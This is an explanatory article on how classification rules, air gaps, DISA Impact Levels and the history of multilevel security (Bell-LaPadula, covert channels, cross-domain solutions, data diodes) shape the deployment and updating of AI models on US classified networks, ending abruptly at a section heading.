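# AI Models on Classified Networks: How Air Gaps and Security Levels Limit Where Models Run and How They Are Updated

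## Classification levels, separate networks and the parts of an AI system

Governments run some AI models on classified networks, which hold secret information and have no direct connection to the internet. Most of these models are large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions and to draft or summarise documents. Most also began as commercial products. A company trains the model on its own machines, and a copy then goes onto the government's. Practice is best documented in the United States, where the most capable commercial models reached Secret and Top Secret networks between 2024 and 2026.

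An air gap is the absence of any direct connection between a network and the internet, or between networks that hold information at different classification levels. It keeps secrets in, but it also prevents the company that trained a model from monitoring, correcting and replacing it at will, as the company could on the open internet. A government that installs a model behind an air gap therefore has to ask what it gains and loses by doing so. Answering that requires some knowledge of the secrecy rules and of the separate parts that make up a chatbot.

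### Levels, clearances and compartments

Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the current US rules for classifying information. Officials choose a level based on the harm they could reasonably expect from disclosure. Information is Confidential if they expect "damage" to national security, Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt between two levels, the lower one applies.

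To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that he or she is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. A Secret clearance alone therefore does not entitle someone to see all Secret information.

Some classified information is further restricted to a compartment, open only to people whom an agency has approved for a named programme or source. Two people with Top Secret clearances may therefore have no right to read each other's files. Only six senior officials and their principal deputies may create a "special access programme" of this kind, unless the president authorises someone else. They can do this only if a statute requires it, or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary criteria for access at its level are not enough to protect it.

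Two smaller provisions of the order, both older than modern chatbots, matter a good deal for AI because much of what people ask language models to do is summarise and combine information. The first requires anyone who extracts or summarises classified information to carry its markings over to the new document, so a model's summary of a Secret report is Secret. The second lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone, so a sufficiently good synthesis of a thousand unclassified reports might have to be classified as Secret.

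### Three networks

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, keeps separate networks for information at different classification levels.

NIPRNet is the unclassified network. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, holds information up to Secret. The Nautilus Institute's *SIPRNET* (2007) collects official descriptions of NIPRNet as a network with controlled access to the internet, and of SIPRNet as the Defense Department's largest network for command and control (directing forces). Those descriptions are old, but the division still holds. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's networking, routes NIPRNet users to the internet through guarded access points, and treats SIPRNet as the Secret network in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*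 (2025).

Above them is JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. It holds Top Secret information and "sensitive compartmented" information, the intelligence agencies' term for material in their compartments. It was designed for those agencies, but a 2019 Department of War article, *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, said an overhaul then under way might extend it to more of the defence establishment and the rest of government.

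These networks are slightly less isolated than the term "air gap" suggests. DISA allows Secret traffic to run over commercial carriers' lines between a government site and a data centre, provided that approved encryption protects it. Travelling officials can also reach SIPRNet over the internet, with encryption and only through approved gateways. The rules forbid exchanging data with outside machines except through those gateways.

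### Impact Levels

The Pentagon rents a growing share of its computing from cloud companies and grades their services by the data they may hold, using a scale of Impact Levels. In the table below, controlled unclassified information means material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard, such as personnel records or technical data. A national security system is used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, and it can be unclassified. The right-hand column gives the regions (groups of data centres) for which AWS, Amazon's cloud company, lists approval.

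| Impact Level | Data it may hold | How users reach it | Who may work on the systems | Amazon regions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet | No restriction by nationality | US East, US West, GovCloud |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | For most Pentagon users, NIPRNet | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | GovCloud |
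| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, and unclassified national security systems | For most Pentagon users, NIPRNet | As for IL4 | GovCloud |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet or other approved Secret circuits | US citizens with clearances | Secret Region |
| IL7 | No definition in DISA's guide; in common use, data above Secret | Not stated | Not stated | None listed |

DISA merged Impact Levels 1 and 3 into 2 and 4. It kept the other numbers to stay consistent with earlier versions, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported. Confidential information has no level of its own and goes into IL6 with Secret information.

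The table follows DISA's January 2025 edition, but the boundary between IL4 and IL5 has apparently moved since. Armis' *Understanding DISA's 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells security software to the Pentagon, describes a July 2025 revision that reserves IL5 for unclassified national security systems and assigns all other controlled data to IL4. The paper deserves some caution because it lists Confidential information under IL4 and IL5, where DISA allows only unclassified data.

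IL7 is a semi-official label that the Pentagon used in May 2026 when it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* described it more vaguely as "highly restricted data". DISA's guide stops at Secret and refers anyone with higher needs to other policies and to the intelligence agencies' own clouds. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it in 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. An outsider therefore cannot look up in the guide what a company had to do to get its model cleared for IL7.

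News reports confuse IL5 with classified use more often than any other level. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own chatbot platform, opened at IL5 in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model. It is meant for sensitive but unclassified work and runs on a guarded network on the unclassified side of the air gap. Services at IL5 can have links to the internet, though DISA expects them to keep working if the Pentagon cuts those links in a conflict.

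### The parts that can be on the wrong side

A chatbot looks like a single program to its users, but the people who set it up on a classified network install at least eight separate parts, any of which can end up on the wrong side of the air gap.

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so suppliers guard them, and a government can use a copy without the supplier's help. The weights are files and easy to copy, but they need software to load them, feed them text and return the result. That software has its own bugs and needs security patches, which normally arrive over the internet. Both the weights and the software need specialised processors, which a government cannot copy and which must be physically present in a building approved for information at the relevant classification level. Some vendors sell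 machines built for such places. Palmer (2025), an executive at Google's public-sector business, announced that the company's air-gapped cloud and a smaller air-gapped appliance had received authorization at IL6.

Safety filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check prompts and answers for things the supplier forbids, such as help with building a weapon. If the supplier runs them on its own servers, copying the model's weights to a classified network does not copy the filters. Someone has to bring in a copy of them too, or the model runs without them.

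Other parts have the opposite problem, because they are created on the classified side and cannot leave. Users' prompts, the reference documents that the system looks up to ground its answers, and the logs of questions and answers may all contain secrets. A supplier would normally read this material to find out whether its model is making mistakes or being misused.

The supplier's engineers, who know why the model behaves as it does, are outside the classified network unless they have clearances and a terminal on it.

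### One prompt, two paths

A logistics officer wants a one-page summary of a report on fuel stocks at a port. If the report is public, she can use a commercial chatbot. She signs in with an email address and pastes the report into her browser, which encrypts the text and sends it to a data centre where the supplier or a cloud company runs the model. A filter checks the prompt, and the chatbot may search the web for newer figures. The model generates the summary a few characters at a time, using weights loaded on processors that serve many other customers. A second filter may check the summary before it appears. The company usually keeps a log. If she marks the answer as wrong, an employee may read the exchange, and a later version of the chatbot may do better.

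If the report had been Secret, she would have caused a spillage, which is when classified information appears on a system not approved for its level. DISA has a remedy for spills in the clouds that the Pentagon rents. The Pentagon holds the encryption keys, so its staff can delete the key to make the stored copies unreadable, without having to tell the cloud company that it held classified text. Her government doesn't hold the keys for a public chatbot, so someone would presumably have to ask the chatbot company to search its storage, backups and logs.

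Conditions change if she has the Secret report and uses the same model at IL6. DISA's rules account for several of the differences, although they were written for cloud services in general and make no special provision for AI. The rest result from the air gap.

1. She signs in at a SIPRNet terminal with a government-issued hardware token. Nobody without a clearance gets this far.

2. Her prompt travels over SIPRNet, or over an encrypted extension of it, to equipment that DISA describes as a "closed self-contained environment". The machines that store data and those that administrators use to manage the service are inside it too.

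3. If a filter checks the prompt, it is the filter that someone brought in, in the version that they brought. A supplier that discovers a new trick for getting around its filters can fix the public service the same afternoon. The fix does not reach this one by itself.

4. There is no web to search. The system can look through Secret documents instead, which the commercial chatbot could never lawfully hold, and for many users that is the point of having it. Need-to-know complicates this. The officer may see only some of the Secret documents on the network, so the software has to check her permissions before it draws on a file, or the summary could tell her things she has no right to learn.

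5. The weights are the same numbers, but they are a fixed copy: they do not change until someone replaces the whole model. If the copy dates from March, she is using March's model in October. The processors serve only federal customers. The cloud company may have built a near-duplicate of its commercial service, yet on a busy day it cannot borrow spare machines from the public one.

6. The summary is Secret, since it condenses a Secret report. She cannot paste it into an email on NIPRNet.

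7. The log stays inside. Under DISA's rules the Pentagon owns what its users put into the service or create there, and the cloud company may not mine it for purposes outside the contract. Records of usage and of suspicious activity belong to the cloud company unless the contract provides otherwise. Owning a log does not get it across the gap, though, and the supplier of the model is often a different company from the one that runs the cloud. It may see nothing at all.

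8. If the summary is wrong, few people can find out why. Anyone with access to the systems must be a US citizen with at least the background investigation for a Secret clearance, and a deeper one if their work could affect the whole government. Even cleaners need an investigation or an escort. The engineer who understands the fault may be a foreign citizen, or may simply never have applied for a clearance. Suppose the engineer writes a correction anyway, from a description of the problem that contains no secrets. Someone then has to bring it in, on a disc or through a cross-domain solution (an approved device or service that inspects data and passes it between levels), and an official may have to decide again that the system's remaining risk is acceptable, a decision called an authorization to operate. Until that happens the officer works with the faulty copy.

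## 1967 to the 1990s: trying to keep several levels in one computer

The Pentagon's first plan for keeping secrets of different levels apart on computers was multilevel security rather than separate networks. In this design, one system holds information of several levels and shows each user only what that user is cleared to see. The Pentagon backed the idea for decades, and research on it cost several billion dollars between about 1980 and 2005. Few of the resulting machines found buyers, but the work produced exact rules for how information may move between levels. Those rules are still the reason it is much easier to bring a file onto a Secret network than to take one off.

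### What time-sharing changed

Early computers ran one batch of work at a time, so an agency could protect a classified job by locking the machine in a vault. This stopped being enough in the late 1960s with time-sharing, which lets a computer serve many people at once by switching rapidly among their programs. Those programs sit in the same memory, so only the operating system prevents one user's program from reading another user's secrets. Operating systems of the period had so many security flaws that whenever programmers fixed one, somebody found another. The alternative was a separate machine for each security level. Paul Karger, then in the US Air Force, described logging off a Confidential system, crossing a yard to another hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day.

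*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by an engineer who worked on many of these systems, describes two Air Force customers that wanted something better. The Military Airlift Command moved mostly unclassified cargo, but sometimes had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle those missions on a mainframe that people without clearances also used. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

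The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had organised a task force on the problem in 1967 under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed environment, where cleared users worked at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not an open one, where uncleared users worked at unguarded terminals. It also concluded that software safeguards alone were not enough, and that putting classified data on an open system was unwise unless its owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. Lipner reads the Ware report as meaning, in effect, that the Airlift Command could not have the system it required.

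The Air Force tried again with a panel under James Anderson, a computer consultant who had served on the Ware task force. The panel met six times in 1972. Its report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), laid out a research programme, justified by an estimate that the lack of secure multilevel computers cost $100 million a year. The report's central idea was the reference monitor, the part of a system that decides whether to allow each attempt to reach information. The monitor must check every attempt, be protected from alteration, and be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

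Something like the monitor already existed. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* described isolating the security mechanism of an ARPA-funded prototype so that people could check that it was correct, but an Air Force review in 1969 had judged that system too risky and limited. Roger Schell, the Air Force major behind the Anderson panel, proposed a working version of the monitor that he called a security kernel. Engineers later used a broader term, the trusted computing base, for all the hardware, software and people whose failure could break the security policy. Most of the later trouble with multilevel computers came from the difficulty of keeping that base small.

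### Bell and LaPadula's rules

In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), Bell and LaPadula gave a general mathematical description of a computer system and precise definitions of "security" and "compromise". Over several reports, they developed this into the Bell-LaPadula model, which provides rules for a monitor to enforce.

Every user, running program and file has a label (L, C). L is a classification level and C is a set of compartments, which may be empty. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

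(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Because both conditions must hold, some labels are not comparable. For example, neither Top Secret with no compartments nor Secret with the compartment ORCHID dominates the other. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains that the labels form a lattice, in which any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both. That label combines the higher of the two levels with all the compartments of either, and a document that draws on two sources should get it. Four levels and ten compartments already allow 4,096 labels.

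Two rules use this relation.

- **No read up.** A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
- **No write down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. Bell and LaPadula called this the star property.

The model also includes a table of permissions, so a user needs the owner's permission for a file as well as a sufficient label. If a system starts in a state that satisfies all these rules, and every operation preserves them, the system will always satisfy them. The proof is a simple induction, but it was useful to engineers because they could check the kernel's operations one by one instead of considering every possible history of the machine.

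Suppose Ann has a Secret clearance with access to the ORCHID compartment, and Ben has a Top Secret clearance with no compartments. They share a computer that holds a fuel report, an ORCHID intelligence file and a war plan.

| | Fuel report (Secret) | ORCHID file (Secret, ORCHID) | War plan (Top Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (Secret, ORCHID) | Read | Read and write | No access |
| Ben (Top Secret) | Read | No access | Read and write |

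Ben cannot open the ORCHID file despite his higher clearance. The reason Ann can read the fuel report but cannot correct a figure in it is less obvious.

The reason is that Ann works with files only through programs. Suppose the computer enforces only the rule against reading up, and Ben wants the ORCHID material. He gives Ann a program that sorts tables. It runs with her access, so when she uses it on the ORCHID file, it sorts the table and also copies the contents into the fuel report. Ben then opens the fuel report, which he is allowed to read, and gets the ORCHID material without anyone having read up. The rule against writing down prevents this. The program runs under Ann's label, which the fuel report's label does not dominate, so the monitor blocks the copy even if Ann notices nothing wrong with the program.

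Programs like Ben's are known as Trojan horses. When the Pentagon discovered that its worldwide command-and-control system was vulnerable to them, it ended up restricting the system to people with Top Secret clearances. *Multilevel security* (Saydjari, 2004) still defined the threat partly as "subverted software operating on behalf of authorized users".

The rules do little to stop people from carrying information to a lower level. Ann can memorise a line of the ORCHID file, log in again at plain Secret and type it into the fuel report. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) includes a note from Tom Van Vleck, who helped build the multilevel features of Multics, an influential time-sharing system that began at MIT. He makes this point and says it looked to him like "a big hole". Governments rely on vetting to reduce this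 risk.

The model also does not specify when labels may change. McLean (1987) described a hypothetical "system Z" that lowers the labels on files when users want to read them. It meets the model's definition of a secure system, yet any user can read any file. Some of Bell and LaPadula's defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changing the label of anything in use. McLean answered that Bell and LaPadula's own published rules for Multics allowed such changes, and that a model that forbade them would be too restrictive to use.

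Real systems often let labels rise during a session. A program starts at a low label and takes on the labels of everything it reads, and every file it then creates, including temporary copies, gets the accumulated label. This is safe, but files drift towards the highest level and the largest set of compartments until hardly anyone may open them, a problem that returned in 2026 with proposals to train AI models on classified files. Somebody then has to move information back down, as when an intelligence analyst turns a Top Secret report into a Secret summary for commanders, or when someone sends an unclassified reply to a classified message. Designers handled such cases with "trusted" programs that were exempt from the rule against writing to a lower level, but Bell and LaPadula's model does not cover how to make those programs safe.

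### Biba's rules and the problem of updates

Labels can protect integrity as well as secrecy. Integrity means how far people can trust data not to be corrupt, and in 1975 Ken Biba proposed a model for it that nearly reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules. A program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. On a heart monitor, for example, ordinary users may read the calibration settings but not change them, while a technician may do both.

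Biba's rules conflict with the secrecy rules whenever someone brings an update from a low network to a high one. For example, administrators may want to install a security patch from the internet on a Secret network. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow this because unclassified data is moving up and no secret escapes, but Biba's rules forbid it because the patch comes from the least trustworthy source and will alter the software that guards the secrets. If a system used one label for both secrecy and integrity, a program could read a file only if each label dominated the other, so the labels would have to be identical and nothing could cross between levels.

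The solution is to give integrity its own labels and have an authorized person or program raise the patch's integrity label after checking its origin and contents. That person or program breaks Biba's rules in the same way that a declassifier breaks Bell and LaPadula's. A new copy of a language model needs the same treatment as a patch. The Pentagon's evaluators issued a separate guide to "trusted distribution" in December 1988, according to the record of their publications kept by NIST (1985), the US standards institute. Enforcing both sets of rules inside one computer proved harder, and according to Neumann, doing so rigorously tends to break most existing applications.

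Fred Cohen showed that the secrecy rules did little against hostile software from lower security levels. In 1983 he took eight hours to write a virus that penetrated a system previously thought to be multilevel secure. A virus can copy itself from Unclassified to Secret without breaking either of Bell and LaPadula's rules.

### The confinement problem and covert channels

Hostile software running at Secret still needs a way to send information down to a lower level. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already asked whether anyone could prevent that. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to be certain that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally gives the customer no sign that anything has happened.

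Lampson listed ways a program could leak a customer's data to the program's owner. The program can keep the data in memory until its owner calls it, or write it to a file that the owner can read. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode data in the amount charged. It can open and close a file that it is only allowed to read, while the owner's program repeatedly tests whether the file is locked. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, in a pattern that another program detects from the system's performance. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, because nobody designed them to carry information.

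His simplest rule was total isolation, meaning that a confined program may not call any other program. This works, but he judged it impractical because any useful program must call the operating system. His workable rules allowed calls, but the program must keep no memory from one use to the next. Anything it calls must either be confined too or be trusted not to help it leak data, and the customer must control whatever it puts into the bill or the system's load. He doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also mentioned a less demanding option for customers who could tolerate some leakage, limiting how much a covert channel could carry.

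*Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a classic example. All users of a computer share a fixed-size table. A Secret program fills the table to send a 1 and leaves space to send a 0. An Unclassified program then tries to add an entry and notes whether it succeeds. Neither program breaks the rules on reading and writing files.

Designers can give each level its own table, but then they must also divide memory, disk and processor time by level, which undermines the sharing of expensive equipment that had made time-sharing attractive. According to Purdue University lecture notes on Lipner's 1975 paper, other kinds of leak can be closed with little overhead, but closing covert channels seems to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". Blocking leaks through timing would require each program to see a clock that depended only on its own activity, and users could still time programs with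 their own watches. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), Proctor and Neumann concluded that the problem called for fundamental changes in the design of multilevel systems.

### The Orange Book

In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted from paying contractors to build secure systems to publishing criteria and rating the products that computer companies built for the general market. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), with Schell as deputy director, issued the ratings. The criteria, formally the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, became known as the Orange Book and remained in force until December 2000.

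The book had seven classes. C1 and C2 covered ordinary controls on users and their files. Systems rated B1 or higher had to label their data and enforce multilevel rules, with stricter design and testing at B2 and B3. The top class, A1, added formal mathematical methods, but people who worked on the criteria still disagree about what it required. Neumann says it required proofs, while Marvin Schaefer, who was there when the centre wrote the criteria, says it required only a specification in a formal language.

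Van Vleck recalls that for ratings of B2 and above, developers had to identify every covert channel and eliminate any that could carry more than one bit per second. Schaefer, who says he never agreed with that figure, attributes it to Schell. How well the limit protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, a ten-megabyte satellite photograph would take about two and a half years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two minutes. Van Vleck thinks the only valid limit for timing channels is zero, and gives the example of a program that sends a single 1 if a certain person ever spoke to a grand jury. No rating could promise zero, because evaluators can measure and slow only the channels that somebody has found, and the remaining shared parts of the machine may contain others.

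Networks caused a different problem because, according to Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the criteria addressed standalone computers. Companion rules allowed a B3 system to hold data from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but never Unclassified and Top Secret together. However, connecting one system of each kind at the Secret level creates a path from Top Secret to Unclassified, even though both systems comply with the rules.

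### What the builders produced

Honeywell, which sold Multics commercially, gave the Air Force Data Services Center a usable system fairly early. It added labels to Multics, with eight levels and eighteen compartments, so that people with Secret clearances could work on a machine that held Top Secret data. Schell wanted to go further and rebuild Multics around a security kernel, but some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The project ran out of money and ended in 1976.

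One part of it survived as SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, which had begun as a secure front end for Multics. Honeywell launched it in 1983 with a minimal kernel, formally verified hardware and software, and up to 32 compartments. It was the first system to earn an A1 rating, and the military used it to run mail guards, filters that normally let messages pass only to higher security levels. Ross Anderson's *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, calls it a "no-expense-spared implementation" of what the Pentagon believed it wanted. SCOMP arrived more than a decade after the Airlift Command's request, and it was a communications processor, not the shared mainframe the command had asked for. Its successor reached only B3 because its makers dropped the formal proofs.

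BLACKER, a family of network encryption devices, entered service in 1989. Encryption devices had normally used separate processors for readable and encrypted text. BLACKER coordinated the two, which made it more flexible but required strong assurance that readable text would not leak out with the encrypted text. Its builders found it extremely difficult to fit the network's own administrative traffic into a scheme of classification levels. As late as 1994, BLACKER was the only communications security device with an A1 evaluation, and few organisations used it.

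Neumann's group used formal methods to analyse the specification of KSOS, a secure version of the Unix operating system, and found problems in about 16 of the 34 kernel commands. The designers eventually fixed most of these problems. Digital Equipment Corporation took a secure kernel for its VAX computers most of the way through A1 evaluation, but Lipner, who led the project, cancelled it because too few customers wanted it.

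Less ambitious products did better. From the late 1980s, several companies sold Unix systems with security labels, and "compartmented mode workstations" let an analyst read Top Secret reports in one window and write a Secret one in another, while stopping her from accidentally pasting text from the first into the second. Ross Anderson judged that these systems did more to keep levels separate than to share information between them.

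### Why buyers turned away

High assurance was expensive partly because so few customers bought it. It also made computers worse at ordinary work. Developers had to modify or rewrite most programs written for normal systems, because those programs expected to keep access to a file once they had opened it. On a multilevel system, they could lose access mid-transaction when a security label rose. Administrators needed special training, and many organisations that bought multilevel systems never used the multilevel features.

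A computer could reveal classified information just by refusing a request. If a Secret user assigned missiles to a ship, an Unclassified clerk would still see an empty hold and might try to book engine spares onto it. If the computer refused, the clerk would learn that something was there. American systems handled this by having the Secret user enter a false cargo for the clerk to see. British systems answered "classified", which kept false entries out of the database, but staff then tended to need the highest clearance to get their work done.

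The Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a stores system meant to cover both routine supplies and nuclear bombs. By the end, almost all of the Secret data turned out to be unchanging material such as old manuals, so the RAF put it on a CD and locked the CD in a safe.

Multilevel security was supposed to save agencies from buying each user several computers. Lipner argues that once computers and network connections became cheap, users would not put up with its restrictions. Businesses had no reason to buy multilevel systems either, because few have anything like a government's classification rules. Van Vleck adds that the NSA, whose centre awarded the ratings, had its own multilevel Multics system, and its staff modified the rules locally in ways that were "probably 'illegal'".

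Steven Bellovin, a security researcher who once tried and failed to build a multilevel system at AT&T, reread the Orange Book after a worm spread across the internet in 1988 and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the worm. The book concentrated on the operating system's kernel, while most recent security failures have been in applications. He also thinks that the difficult decisions are about which information may pass between levels, and that a kernel cannot make them because they depend on what the information means.

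### The case for trying again

Some researchers think the Pentagon gave up on multilevel security too soon. Saydjari asked in 2004 whether the need for it had really declined. *Overview of a High Assurance Architecture for Distributed Multilevel Security* (Irvine, Levin and colleagues, 2004) described a way to build it around ordinary PCs and existing single-level networks, with a small number of trusted components, so that users would not have to abandon their normal software as earlier systems had required.

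Neumann, who worked on Multics in the 1960s, makes the fullest case. He argues that the Orange Book assumed nobody could compromise the hardware, so the software kernels it encouraged ran on hardware no one had secured. He puts his hopes in CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge University and his own institute, SRI International, in which the hardware checks which parts of memory each piece of a program may access. He would start with modest subsystems in controlled settings, and accepts that doing this across the open internet would be prohibitively expensive. He calls himself a "conservative optimist" and says the whole idea may be a losing battle.

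Neumann and Lipner are partly explaining different failures. Better hardware would address the complaint that nobody could trust the kernels, but it would do little for an analyst who has to write to a lower level to finish her report. By Lipner's account, such inconvenience did more to drive customers away than doubts about the proofs. Neumann's argument looks strongest for machines that hold several levels side by side and pass almost nothing between them, but the Airlift Command wanted much more than that in 1970.

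## The 1990s to the 2010s: one network per level

Multilevel computers sold poorly, and the Pentagon meanwhile bought separate sets of ordinary computers for each classification level. It gave each level its own network and allowed a few guarded connections between them. AI models on classified networks run under this arrangement today.

Kang, Moore and Moskowitz of the Naval Research Laboratory, in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (1997), raised two objections to multilevel machines besides their cost and inconvenience. The machines did not scale to large distributed networks, and they lagged behind commercial products because evaluation took so long. Kang and colleagues wanted the military to use commercial products for general computing and small special-purpose devices to keep the levels apart.

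### System high

Separate networks normally run at system high, which means that everyone on a network is cleared for its highest level and staff handle everything on it at that level. Security then depends much less on the operating system. If a bug shows one user another user's file, he is at least cleared for it, though he may have no need to know what it contains. Agencies can therefore run ordinary commercial software.

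The drawback is that a file takes its level from the network, not its contents. Staff must treat a canteen menu typed on SIPRNet as Secret until someone reviews it and approves its release.

*Improving Inter-Enclave Information Flow for a Secure Strike Planning Application* (Froscher, Goldschlag and colleagues, 1995) describes how separation affected a Navy system for tracking ships and planning missions. Most sites ran two copies of the system, one at a lower classification level and one at a higher. Each copy had its own database, and analysts on each corrected their own maps. Updates from the lower copy reached the higher one mainly on tape. The same ship could have a different track number in each copy, which made coordination difficult and could lead to faulty plans. Analysts at the higher level might also learn that a merchant ship marked as neutral was not neutral, and have no easy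 way to correct the lower map.

Other governments made the same choice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls one network per level the standard model and says it is popular because it is simple. The 2021 update adds that Australia had no authorised multilevel systems.

### Three kinds of crossing

People on separate networks still need to share information, so agencies join the networks with cross-domain solutions. These come in three types.

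A transfer solution moves files or messages from one network to another. An access solution lets someone at one terminal use desktops on several networks without moving files between them. It sends keystrokes and mouse movements down to the lower network and a picture of the screen back up. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a briefing by a Pentagon official, says access solutions are the most widely deployed type. They save desk space because an analyst no longer needs a separate computer for each level.

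The user of an access solution must be cleared for the highest network involved, and the main danger is typing something into the wrong window. Chatbots increase this danger because people use them by typing. An analyst at a Top Secret terminal who describes her problem too fully to a chatbot on SIPRNet has caused a spillage. Using a lower machine to reach a higher desktop is riskier still. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says nobody should ever reach classified systems this way, because a compromised lower machine could record the screen and send its own commands.

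A multilevel solution applies the old multilevel idea on a smaller scale, mostly to databases and file stores. Agencies usually pair it with a transfer solution that changes the labels.

### One report on its way down

A maintenance officer has written a two-page report on SIPRNet about a faulty valve. The report contains no secrets, but it counts as Secret because she wrote it on that network, and the valve's manufacturer can read it only on an unclassified one. She submits it to a transfer solution. These products differ in the number and order of their stages, but the Australian guidance describes roughly the following process.

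The device blocks everything by default. It first checks who she is and whether she may send files to that destination. It then ends her network connection, takes out the file and later opens a new connection on the far side, so an attack hidden in the network traffic itself does not get across.

The device then checks the file's format. It accepts only a few file types and tests whether the file has the structure its type requires, so a program renamed to look like a document fails. If the report contains an embedded spreadsheet, the device extracts it and checks it separately.

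A content filter then looks for secrets, and can search for classification markings and forbidden words. Fixed-format military messages are easier to check because they have a classification field that the device can compare with the destination. Word-processor files are harder because they may contain deleted paragraphs, comments and other material not visible on the page. Many devices therefore take the file apart, discard whatever does not belong and build a clean copy, or convert it into another format that keeps the meaning but changes the underlying bytes.

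A malware scan follows, although it matters more for files going up. It may include antivirus software and a "detonation chamber", a sealed machine where the file is opened to see what happens. A US security control that The Aerospace Corporation reproduces calls for "redundant and independent filtering mechanisms for each data type", so that one faulty product does not leave the crossing unprotected. Forcepoint's sales brief *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* suggests that vendors read this as two filters for each type.

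Then a person who knows the subject reviews the report and approves its release. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are bad at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often. A reviewer can manage two pages about a valve but could not manage a month of chatbot logs from a whole command.

Finally, the device records the decision and releases the file through a one-way link. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015) requires correct markings on anything that moves between networks this way. If a component fails, the device should normally stop all traffic until someone fixes it. It should also give people on the lower network no hint about why it refused a transfer.

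Files moving up to a more classified network pass through similar stages, but the main concern is keeping harmful content out. Froscher and colleagues argued that structured database records moving up should not need human review, because they carry no secrets out and are not programs.

None of this stops someone determined to smuggle data. According to the Australian guidance, there are practically unlimited ways to hide data inside a valid file, and a cross-domain solution can only reduce how much gets through.

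### Data diodes and the Pump

The one-way link is usually a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes a simple version, in which a light-emitting diode on one side sends to a photodetector on the other. The receiving side cannot send light back, so no software on either network can reverse the flow. The Navy's ship-tracking sites used a cruder equivalent, a serial cable with one pin cut. A two-way crossing normally has two diodes, each with its own filters.

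Diodes are easy to trust but make communication less reliable. Network software normally relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived and request anything missing. Route Fifty's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005), a hands-on test of a commercial diode, found that video streamed across surprisingly well, but the receiving machine had to be at least as powerful as the sender because it could not report lost data or signal the sender to slow down.

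Allowing confirmations to pass back down would solve this but open a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. A hostile program on the higher network could signal a 1 by confirming a message quickly and a 0 by confirming it slowly.

The Naval Research Laboratory's answer was a device called the Pump, which it first described in 1993. The lower network sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer that survives a power cut. The Pump itself then confirms receipt, and separately passes the message up. It cannot simply confirm at once, because if the higher network were slow the buffer would fill. It therefore waits for a random time, whose average follows the higher network's recent response times. If the last *m* responses took t₁ to tₘ, the average is

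T = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ) / m.

If *m* is 50 and a hostile program delays one response by a second, T rises by only a fiftieth of a second, and the random variation around T helps hide the change. An observer on the lower network can still tell roughly how fast the higher one is working. The designers could adjust the Pump's settings to make that leak as small as security officials required.

Only programs that need nothing back except a bare confirmation can use the Pump. Its designers also decided against letting a program on the lower network connect to any program it chose on the higher one, since a hostile program could then find out what was running there.

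Because official approval could take a long time, Froscher and colleagues also designed an interim version with a plain optical link, which they called "secure by inspection". It could not recover lost data automatically, so a person would have to intervene.

### Raise the Bar

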